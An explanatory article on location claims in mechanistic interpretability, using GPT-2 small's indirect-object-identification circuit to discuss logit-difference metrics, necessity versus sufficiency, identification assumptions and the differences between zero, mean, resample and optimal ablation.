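# Locational causal claims about model components in mechanistic interpretability

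## Transformer components, behaviours and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability research examines the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Many of its findings are location claims, meaning claims that certain parts of a model, often a handful out of hundreds or thousands, are causally involved in something the model does, such as completing a sentence with the right name or refusing a harmful request. A location claim can be true even when nobody knows what the parts compute or how they connect.

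Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Transformers are also fairly easy to analyse in parts because they are modular, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and the modules' outputs are added together.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still study, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The clause "After John and Mary went to the store," is nine tokens, including the comma. Most tokens include the space before the word, so " Mary" is a single token.

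At each position in the text the model outputs one number for every token in the vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(logit of token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

The output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

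To get from tokens to logits, the model first looks up a vector for each token and adds another vector for its position. In GPT-2 small these vectors have 768 entries. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each position and updates layer by layer. GPT-2 small has twelve layers. Each contains twelve attention heads and one MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and each updates the stream by addition:

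x_out = x_in + head outputs + MLP output

The heads take x_in as their input, and the MLP block then takes x_in plus the heads' output, an order the formula doesn't show. Applying the formula twelve times gives a final vector equal to the original embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP block in the network. The residual stream is a running sum through which the layers communicate, and it does no processing itself, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One last matrix converts the final vector into logits.

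Before a component takes its input from the stream, the model normalises the vector to a standard size. The scaling factor depends on everything in the stream, so the contributions are not strictly independent. But for any one input the factor is a single number, and researchers usually hold it fixed and treat the stream as a plain sum.

The network is natural to draw as a graph because each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. For example, the input to a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting layers from zero) at a given position is a sum of 118 terms: the embedding and the outputs of 108 earlier heads and nine earlier MLP blocks. Each term is an edge, a connection through which one component's output enters another's input. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can intervene on, from a single neuron to a whole layer. A circuit is a subset of the components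 or edges that researchers propose is responsible for a behaviour.

### Heads, neurons and SAE features

Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and all the earlier ones, and the weights sum to one. It then takes a weighted average of what the residual stream holds at those positions, after one matrix (W_V) has picked out part of each vector, and a second matrix (W_O) maps the average back into the stream:

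head output at position i = W_O × sum over j of (weight from i to j) × W_V × x_j

If nearly all the head's attention weight at the final " to" falls on " Mary", the head adds to the stream at " to" a transformed copy of part of what the stream held at " Mary". That information may not be about the name Mary, since earlier layers may have added other information at the same position. The heads within a layer run independently, and their outputs are added together. Researchers label heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

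An MLP block works on each position separately. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers (3,072 in GPT-2 small), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. Each number in the long list, after the nonlinear function, is the activation of one neuron. Each neuron adds its own fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by its activation, so the block's output is a sum over neurons, just as an attention layer's output is a sum over heads.

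As Barez and colleagues describe, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. One response is to look for directions in activation space that do not line up with single neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, smaller network that researchers train on a component's activations. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called SAE features, and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of only a few of them. Features often respond to a narrower range of inputs than neurons do. However, they come from the trained autoencoder rather than the original model, and the autoencoder reconstructs the activations only approximately.

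### A behaviour to measure: indirect object identification

A location claim also needs a behaviour, and an experiment needs a number that measures it. The standard example comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), who studied GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". The first clause names two people, the second repeats the giver's name, and the right answer is the other name. The researchers called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated thousands of such sentences from fifteen templates by varying the names, places and objects.

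The behaviour metric for IOI is the logit difference at the last position:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

TransformerLens, a software library that many interpretability researchers use, has a worked notebook called *Exploratory Analysis Demo*. In the notebook's first prompt, John and Mary go to the store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, but the text stops just before the recipient's name. GPT-2 small gives " Mary" a logit of 18.09 and " John" a logit of 15.35, a difference of 2.74. The matching probabilities are 70.07% and 4.54%, so "Mary" is about fifteen times as likely as "John", and fifteen is roughly e to the power 2.74. The ratio of the two probabilities always equals e to the power of the logit difference, because the softmax denominator is the same for both names and cancels. The logit difference is therefore the log-odds of one name against the other, as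 *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a paper on a later version of these experiments, notes. If the difference is zero, the names are equally likely, and if it is negative, the wrong name is more likely.

Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name still received an average probability of only 49%, because much of the probability went to words that are not names. In the bottle-of-milk sentence, for example, " the" gets 4.67%, slightly more than " John". The logit difference measures the model's preference between the two names, so a component that raises both names' logits equally leaves it unchanged.

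Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend the metric in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, partly for that reason and partly because logits are close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so the contributions of components add up. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 raises the logit difference by 1, whatever the other heads are doing. Its effect on probabilities is less consistent, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

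The metric can still mislead. It rises when the logit for "Mary" rises or the logit for "John" falls, and if a model favours the wrong name, damage that flattens all its predictions will look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. Single prompts are also noisy. Across eight IOI prompts in the TransformerLens demo, the difference ranged from 1.72 to 5.77, and some of this variation is unrelated to the task. A constant term in the model's last normalisation step favours " John" over " Mary" by a full unit on every prompt. The demo therefore uses each sentence twice, swapping the two people's roles the second time, so that any standing preference for a name cancels in the average.

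The best-known IOI components are the "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, late in the network. Wang and colleagues found them by tracing effects backwards from the logits, and argue that they attend from the last position to the correct name and copy it into the output. As evidence, they calculated what each head would produce if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Calling these heads "name movers" attributes a function to them, which a location claim does not require.

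### Setting a value by hand

An intervention sets an internal value by hand and lets the rest of the network run. Suppose the component is head 9.9. The researcher feeds in the prompt, and the model computes as usual up to layer 9. There the researcher swaps the head's output for some other vector. Everything downstream then recomputes from the altered residual stream, and the researcher reads off the new logit difference. If it was 2.74 before and is 1.90 after (an invented figure), the effect of the intervention is 0.84. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write this in general form in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal interpretability:

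effect = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here m is the behaviour metric, x the prompt and z the component. The component takes the value z₁ naturally, and the researcher imposes z₂; "do" is the usual notation for imposing a value rather than observing it. The size of the effect depends on z₂, which might be zero, the component's average value over many inputs or its value on another prompt.

This is stronger evidence than finding that a component is active during the behaviour. For example, heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small attend to the names much as the three name movers do, so someone looking only at attention patterns would probably group all five together. But 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the name they attend to. By the estimate in the TransformerLens demo, 10.7 alone raises the odds of the wrong name over the right one about sevenfold. When Wang and colleagues replaced what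 the name movers send to the logits, the logit difference fell sharply, but it rose when they did the same to 10.7 and 11.10.

A locational causal claim is also stronger than a finding that some piece of information can be decoded from a component. Researchers usually decode information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property of the input from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. For example, a probe at the final " to" might recover whether John and Mary went to a store or a park, but this would not show that the model's choice between their names depends on the place. The probe may also have learned to compute the property itself instead of reading out something the model had already computed. Mueller and colleagues observe that probing studies often made claims without checking them causally.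 They class sparse autoencoders as correlational too, because training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations does not test whether a feature affects the output. Intervening on the feature does test this, at least for the prompts in the experiment.

The practice has two precursors. One is the lesion study in neuroscience, which infers what a brain region does from what a patient or an animal loses when the region is damaged. The classic case is Paul Broca's work in the 1860s, which linked loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. The other is causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting an effect according to the route it takes. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly and also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought the method to language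 models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators. Other researchers had already forced individual neurons on or off in image generators and translation systems, but Mueller and colleagues credit this work with making the approach popular. Networks have a great advantage over patients here, because researchers can run a model on the same sentence with and without an intervention, but can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

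The behaviour in that first study was gender bias. Given "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he". With "man" in place of "nurse", the figures were 2.4% and 31.5%. To measure how much of this shift passes through a given neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man". For attention heads, they used sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and gave the heads the attention weights they would have had with "he". In GPT-2 small, changing ten heads together had as much effect as changing all 144. Most of the other 134 contributed little, but many reduced the effect, which is part of the reason ten heads could match the whole set.

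## What a location claim asserts and what it leaves open

Vig and colleagues found that changing ten attention heads in GPT-2 small shifted gender bias as much as changing all 144. This showed where much of the effect arises, but not what the ten heads do. The Mechanistic Validity framework (2026) is an online guide to the evidence interpretability claims need. Its page *Implementational Mode* calls claims about location "topographic" because they amount to a map. The framework treats them as the default conclusion from any ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a value meant to carry no information about the current input.

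### The definition and its blanks

A component c belongs to the claimed set if intervening on it changes the average behaviour metric by more than a stated threshold:

effect(c) = average over x in D of [m(x) − m(x | do(c = r))]

c is in the set if the size of effect(c), ignoring its sign, is greater than τ

Here D is the collection of inputs, m the metric, r the replacement value and τ (tau) the threshold. Because the sign of the effect doesn't matter, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the logit difference, can belong to the set along with the name movers. Under the framework, neighbouring components outside the set should have negligible effects. If they don't, the damage may depend little on which components are in the set.

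"Head 9.9 is involved in IOI" is therefore incomplete. It leaves out D, m, r and τ, and different choices can produce different sets.

The inputs matter because a model may handle similar sentences differently. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence about the recipient, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause about giving, so that both names appeared twice. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from under 1%. Some heads in the circuit also attended to the extra "Mary", which is absent from the standard templates. The original list of heads is a finding about those templates and may not hold for every sentence in which one person gives something to another.

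The choice of replacement value can completely hide a component's effect. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so a head's average output over IOI sentences still carries the information that a name is repeated. If a head only signaled the repetition, replacing its output with that average would change nothing. Wang and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three different names.

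The metric can hide components too, as the logit difference does with any head that raises both names equally.

A location claim also depends on what counts as one component. In the IOI study, the unit is a head at a particular token position, and removing a head at one position is a milder intervention than removing it everywhere. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network. They compare this to biology, where ecosystems, organs and cells can all be legitimately studied, and the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to explain or control.

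*FlyHack* (2026) adds which trained network is meant to the list of things a claim should specify. The paper tests claims about a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow the wiring of a real fly. Even with this constraint, the circuits that met the paper's criterion differed between separately trained copies of the model.

Finally, a location claim leaves open how large an effect a component must have to count. For each of the 26 heads in their circuit, Wang and colleagues report how much the logit difference changes when they remove the head, usually after removing certain other heads. With a threshold of 5% of the full model's logit difference, 21 of the 26 heads qualify. At 20%, only eight do, and none of the three name movers is among them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, quote a maxim that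 applies here, that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision".

### Four readings of "causally involved"

Even when a location claim specifies everything else, "causally involved" can mean that a component is necessary on its own, that it is necessary together with others, that it belongs to a set that is sufficient, or just that it contributes. The IOI results include an example of each.

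The first MLP block of GPT-2 small is individually necessary. When Wang and colleagues replaced its output, the logit difference changed sign, so the model preferred the giver's name. Replacing any one of the other eleven MLP blocks had little effect, but replacing all eleven at once lowered the logit difference to −1.1, about as low as replacing the first block did. The eleven later blocks are jointly necessary, although none is individually necessary, and a researcher who tested them only one at a time would have missed them all.

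To test whether a set is sufficient, researchers keep the set and replace everything else. The model kept 87% of its logit difference when the 26 heads were intact and all other heads were set to their average outputs. This is sufficiency relative to a baseline in which the replaced heads still supplied grammatical information, because the averages came from sentences with the same grammar. The MLP blocks also stayed intact, and the model can't do the task without them. The experiment therefore supports the claim that these 26 heads are enough if the MLP blocks work normally and the other heads supply typical values.

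A component only contributes if removing it changes the metric, perhaps only under certain conditions, but does not determine the outcome. Heads 9.0 and 11.9 are on the IOI list because removing either one from a circuit that has already lost several more important heads lowers the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the full model's score. The name movers are also contributors by this test. Removing all three from the full model lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensate. The sharp fall they are known for came from an experiment that held the other heads fixed.

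If τ in the formula above is close to the whole of the metric, only necessary components pass, and if τ is small, contributors pass too. *Implementational Mode* uses the word "necessity" for its main test, but the test only requires that ablation reliably degrade the behaviour, and many contributors would meet that requirement. No value of τ turns the formula into a test of sufficiency. For example, if a network contained two copies of a circuit and either could produce the answer, each copy would be sufficient and neither would be necessary.

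### Checking a list of ten heads

The framework illustrates a location claim with a list of ten heads in GPT-2 small and cites the IOI study as the source of the list. The table compares this list with the 26 heads in the study and uses the study's class names.

| Class | Heads listed by Wang and colleagues | Heads among the framework's ten |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | none |
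| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | none |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 5.5, 6.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 7.3, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | none |
| In none of these classes | – | 5.1, 7.10, 8.11 |

Seven of the ten heads match the published circuit. The other three, 5.1, 7.10 and 8.11, are not in it, and the list leaves out 7.9 and the name mover 10.0. The framework also describes each head as having an effect under both zero and mean ablation, but the study used only mean ablation because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results. The example shows the form of a location claim, but it isn't a reliable source for which heads matter in IOI.

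Whatever the example, the framework requires at least two kinds of ablation, a comparison with neighbouring heads and with a random set of the same size, and the name of the procedure that found the components, since different procedures can return different sets. Testing one head on one prompt with one method isn't enough, and neither is showing that a component is highly active.

### From location to algorithm

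In the Mechanistic Validity framework, a location claim is the weakest in a series of claims. The others are about how the components connect, what each one does, what information they carry and what procedure they perform together, and each needs its own evidence. The table applies the series to the four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject of the second clause, John in the usual example).

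| Claim | What it would say about the S-inhibition heads | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Location | They are involved in IOI | Ablation with suitable controls |
| Wiring | Their output feeds the name movers | Interventions on the connection itself |
| Function | They turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | A stated input-output rule that holds on new inputs |
| Represented content | Their output encodes which name is repeated and where it first appeared | Evidence that the output stands for this information |
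| Algorithm | They carry out one step of "find the names, drop the repeated one, output the other" | Evidence for the order of the steps, and that the procedure produces the behaviour |
| Computation | This procedure is a good solution to a definite problem in language | An account of why, with errors where the problem itself is unclear |

Wang and colleagues established much more than the location of these heads. Removing all four from the circuit left a logit difference of only 0.24. To establish how the heads are connected, they used path patching, which changes what one head sends to another along a chosen path while the remaining heads keep their original outputs. When they changed what the four heads send to the name movers, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

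They then tested what information the four heads send by replacing the heads' normal output with their output on altered sentences. In one experiment, the altered sentence had the same giver but swapped the order of the first two names, so the heads carried the right name but the wrong position. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. When the position was right but the name was a random one, it fell only to 2.45. With both signals reversed, it was −3.16, close to the normal result with the sign flipped. The heads therefore seem to carry both kinds of information, and position matters more. Simple ablation could not have shown this, because removing a head removes everything it carries.

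The order of the steps is partly a matter of convention. The framework puts wiring before function, while *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts a component's causal role before the organisation of those roles. A researcher can test whether a head copies names without knowing which earlier heads feed it, or map the connections first. The framework also treats a successful sufficiency test as support for moving from a claim about location to one about wiring. This seems too lenient, since a set of heads can be sufficient even when none of the connections between them are known.

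Hu and colleagues use two cases from neuroscience to show that a component's involvement in a behavior doesn't establish its role. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions downstream, so the immediate loss of song is a poor guide to what the silenced region normally does. In mice preparing a movement during a delay, silencing one side of a motor area disturbs its activity only briefly, but after both sides are silenced, the activity doesn't recover before the delay ends. Comparing the two interventions revealed that either side can maintain the plan and that each can restore the other. For any proposed role, Hu and colleagues recommend predicting, before an intervention, which downstream quantities it should change and which it should leave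 alone.

Even the claim at the top of the series is open to doubt. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as first finding a minimal part of the network that drives a behaviour and then attaching an algorithm to it. A good match with the algorithm is necessary for the interpretation to be right, but it doesn't guarantee that the network implements that algorithm.

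### Whether a location explains anything

The framework's idea of a location claim comes from two philosophy of science books, *Discovering Complexity* by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson and *Explaining the Brain* by Carl Craver. Bechtel and Richardson distinguish decomposition, which divides a system into parts, from localization, which assigns functions to the parts. Decomposition can fail when the parts interact so strongly that their separate contributions don't sum to the behavior of the whole, and localization can fail when a function is spread over many parts. Broca's work on speech was localization by these definitions. A location claim about a transformer is weaker because it assigns no function.

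For Craver, a mechanism consists of parts, their activities and their organisation, so a list of parts does not describe a mechanism. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, apply much the same standard to language models. They also draw on the philosopher James Woodward, for whom X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y with everything else held fixed. An ordinary ablation doesn't hold everything else fixed, because the later layers recompute. The measured effect includes the changes in those layers, so the component may be an indirect cause. Millière and Buckner add that networks often spread information over many neurons, each of which serves several purposes, which makes it hard to infer a neuron's function from the damage caused by removing it.

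Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that some researchers want more than parts and roles, and reserve the word "mechanistic" for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads, one of the field's best-known discoveries, fall short of this standard. They help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it, but a complete explanation would also cover how the model recognises the repeating pattern and turns the attended token into a prediction. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that the standard would exclude most early work in the field and had not been widely adopted. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise expect a causal chain without unexplained gaps.

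*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) requires an understanding of the causal pathway from input to output, but it also argues that a system is more interpretable the more it supports localisation. Localisation doesn't guarantee that understanding, since each behaviour of a network could sit in its own small block without anyone understanding what happens inside the blocks.

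In defence of location claims, Williams and colleagues point out that a main virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they support intervention. A location claim provides some of that support, because it identifies which part to change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, and that someone making a crude intervention needs less detail than someone who wants to guarantee how a model will behave.

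A location gives causal information of the kind Woodward's account covers, namely what would happen to the metric if a given part took a given value. It doesn't explain why GPT-2 small prefers "Mary" to "John". The complete path works better as a goal than as a minimum requirement, since even the IOI study, which left the MLP blocks largely unexamined, would not meet that requirement.

### Identification assumptions

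In econometrics, a causal effect is "identified" if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that interpretability researchers should state such assumptions too. They list three for activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. The targeted components must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate pathways that are normally dormant, and the metric must capture the behaviour the claim is about.

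How much of this a researcher has to assume depends on the claim. Suppose a researcher claims only that replacing the output of head 9.9 with a certain average lowers the logit difference by a certain amount on certain prompts. This can be true even if other pathways exist. The assumption about dormant pathways matters when the researcher concludes that head 9.9 plays the same role when nobody intervenes, and the assumption about completeness matters when the researcher calls a set of heads *the* circuit.

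Lin and Liu audited published papers to see whether researchers state these assumptions. In a first sample of ten, none had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Eight relied wholly or partly on a validation score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, instead of stating their assumptions. In a second sample of 30, none had such a section either, and between 19 and 26 made the same substitution, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the two coders.

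The result for the 30 papers is weaker than it sounds because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic information such as venue and year, and an abstract would hardly ever reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The smaller audit included searches of the main text but had only one coder. Lin and Liu chose both samples deliberately instead of at random, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common the problem is across the field.

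Lin and Liu also misdescribe the IOI study. They say it patched ten heads, but its circuit has 26. They also say it never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways, but Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when others fail, designed a test for missing pathways because of them, and reported that their circuit failed the hardest version of that test.

The proposal doesn't depend on the audit. Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether a claim is causal and what strategy identifies it, number the assumptions in the main text, test each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. They recognise that such sections could become boilerplate, and suggest reviewers look for real tests.

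### Pearl's ladder and necessity

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims using the causal ladder of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three rungs, which they illustrate with refusals:

- Association: do certain activations tend to occur when the model refuses a request?
- Intervention: does changing those activations change how often the model refuses?
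- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, would a different activation have made it refuse?

Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could imply more than the evidence supported. The figure depends heavily on how they read ordinary verbs. They treat "encodes" as possibly expressing a counterfactual claim, but acknowledge that such wording may just be convention.

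They place ablation and patching on the middle rung. In their view, patching can show that intervening on a set of components is sufficient to shift the model's behaviour, but not that the set is necessary. They put necessity on the top rung because it concerns what would have happened on a specific input without those components, and they argue that it requires a structural model specifying what stays fixed.

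This is a serious obstacle in medicine because a doctor sees each patient either with the drug or without it. Pearl's method for such cases is to infer the background conditions from what actually happened, change the variable of interest, and work out the result under the same conditions.

The background conditions for a neural network's output are the prompt and the weights, and the researcher has both. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, networks are deterministic, experiments on them are perfectly reproducible, and researchers can intervene at any point. So a researcher can run the prompt normally, run it again with the components replaced, and compare the two outputs. If the output is sampled text rather than logits, both runs must use the same random seed. Joshi and colleagues define necessity by this kind of comparison, between the actual output on an input and the output on the same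 input with the components set to zero. Rerunning the prompt also holds all other external factors fixed, as their definition of a counterfactual requires.

Joshi and colleagues' argument fails as a general claim that interventions on a network can't establish necessity, and the word "sufficient" is part of the problem. If replacing the first MLP block reverses the model's preference on a prompt, the *replacement* was sufficient to reverse it. The block's original output was therefore necessary for the original preference, at least compared with that replacement. Joshi and colleagues themselves recommend separate tests for sufficiency and necessity as a practical step.

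Most papers report averages, but a 50% average drop in logit difference could mean that every prompt lost half its logit difference or that half the prompts lost all of it. Reporting results for each prompt would distinguish these cases. The effect of removing a component also depends on the replacement value and on whether later components can react. Showing that a set of components is necessary for a behaviour doesn't show that it is the only set that could support that behaviour.

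Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to test than counterfactuals about activations. Rerunning GPT-2 small with head 9.9's output set to its average value shows what the model would have output in that case. But to find out what the model would have output without the information that "John" is repeated, researchers must first show which activations carry that information.

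## Removing a component: zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

An ablation experiment, such as setting the output of head 9.9 to its average value, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and a behaviour metric.
2. Run the intact model on every prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the model again, overwriting the component's activation with the replacement value, and record the metric again.
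4. Subtract the second figure from the first for each prompt, and average the differences.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, followed these steps with GPT-2 small and a copying task. Each prompt had a form like "tree lamp fish road. tree lamp fish", which should continue with "road", and the metric was the natural logarithm of the probability of the right word. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts, picked the five with the largest effects, and tested them on 100 new prompts. The new prompts matter because the heads at the top of any ranking are there partly by luck. Removing one of the five lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third.

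Even the overwriting step is easy to get wrong. Standard code for GPT-2 joins 64 numbers from each of a layer's twelve heads into a list of 768, then multiplies the list by one matrix that holds the W_O matrices of all twelve heads. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before this multiplication. Huang found an existing program that instead zeroed 64 of the 768 numbers that the multiplication outputs, which removes part of every head's contribution and doesn't fully remove any head. The effects from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

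The metric must also be able to change when an ablation damages the model. GPT-2 small chose the right word on 99.5% of the copying prompts and got none of a set of simple additions right. Accuracy on the additions can't fall any further, and on the copying prompts the right word can lose a lot of probability and still rank first, which leaves accuracy unchanged. The log probability of the right answer shows damage in both cases.

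### Four replacement values

The four common ablations differ only in the replacement value r. In the table, a(x) is the component's activation on prompt x, and D is again the set of prompts.

| Ablation | Replacement value | Question behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | r = 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | r = average of a(x′) over all x′ in D | Does it matter that the activation varies between prompts? |
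| Resample | r = a(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | Does it matter that the activation comes from this prompt and not another one? |
| Optimal | r = the constant that does the least damage over D | How well could the model do if this component carried no information about the prompt? |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, decomposes the activation as a(x) = μ + δ(x), where μ is the mean and δ(x) is the part that varies with the prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Resampling keeps μ and replaces δ(x) with the δ(x′) of another prompt.

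Each replacement value has a drawback. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, because zero has no special meaning as an activation. But the mean may be a value that never occurs. A neuron that is always at +1 or −1 could have a mean of 0. The mean also depends on the prompts used to compute it, which is why Wang and colleagues took theirs from sentences with three different names. Resampling uses only values that the model produces, but they carry information about the wrong prompt. A name mover's output from a sentence about Alice will push the model towards "Alice" in a sentence about Mary. The result also depends on which prompt the researcher draws, so a stable average requires many draws.

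### A component that supplies an offset

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite impressions of the same component. Suppose the logit difference on every prompt is 1 + c, where c is the component's contribution. If c is 3.1 on half the prompts and 2.9 on the other half, the intact model's logit difference is 4.1 or 3.9, with an average of 4.

| Ablation | Value of c | Average logit difference | Average size of the change on one prompt |
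|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 or 2.9 | 4 | – |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean | 3 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Resample | 3.1 or 2.9 at random | 4 | 0.1 |
| Optimal (with squared error as the loss) | 3 | 4 | 0.1 |

Zero ablation removes three quarters of the average logit difference, so the component looks essential. Mean ablation leaves the average unchanged and changes the logit difference on each prompt by only 0.1. Both results are correct, because the component supplies an offset of about 3 and almost no prompt-specific information.

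The evidence that the component carries little information is the small change on individual prompts, not the unchanged average. When the metric is a plain sum like this one, replacing c with its mean never changes the average. If c were 6 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, mean ablation would still leave the average at 4, although every prompt would change by 3. In IOI, mean ablation does lower the average, because the right answer differs between prompts. A name mover raises "Mary" on one prompt and "Alice" on another, so its average output doesn't favour the right name on either.

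A real case similar to the example occurs in image models. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) studies models that divide an image into patches and process them as tokens. Some of these models have four additional tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any part of the image. In the smaller of two DINOv3 models, replacing the registers with zeros reduced classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Accuracy was 62.1% when they were replaced with their average values, and 62.0% when they were replaced with registers from other images. Classification accuracy therefore depends on having register-like values in those positions, but hardly on which image the values come from.

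In contrast, replacing the token that summarises the whole image with its average left accuracy at 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 categories and the same accuracy as zeroing the token gave. The classifier needs the part of this token that varies between images.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, begin by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the component. They point out that a replacement value can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the prompt, and spoofing adds false information. Replacing a name mover's output on a sentence about Mary with its output on a sentence about Alice removes a signal for "Mary" (deletion) and adds one for "Alice" (spoofing). The false signal may also conflict with information from other components, giving later layers a combination that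 never occurred in training.

A measure of importance should count deletion and leave out spoofing. Li and Janson's solution is to search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x in D of L(M(x | do(c = a)), M(x))

M(x) is the intact model's output on prompt x, and L measures how far the ablated model's output is from M(x). There is no formula for a*, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

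Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation all use a replacement that is independent of the current prompt, so all four delete all the information the component carried about that prompt. If one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Optimal ablation uses the constant with the lowest loss, so zero and mean ablation can't do better. Resampling can't either, because its loss is an average of the losses from many constants. Any loss the other three methods add beyond that of optimal ablation is therefore due to spoofing.

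Li and Janson ablated attention heads and MLP blocks one at a time in GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation. By their account, about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation and nearly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation came from spoofing.

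They also compared each ablation method's ranking of components with the ranking from a more careful method, which takes the replacement from a matched prompt with different names. Optimal ablation agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. Unlike the more careful method, optimal ablation doesn't need matched prompts, which can be difficult or impossible to design for some tasks.

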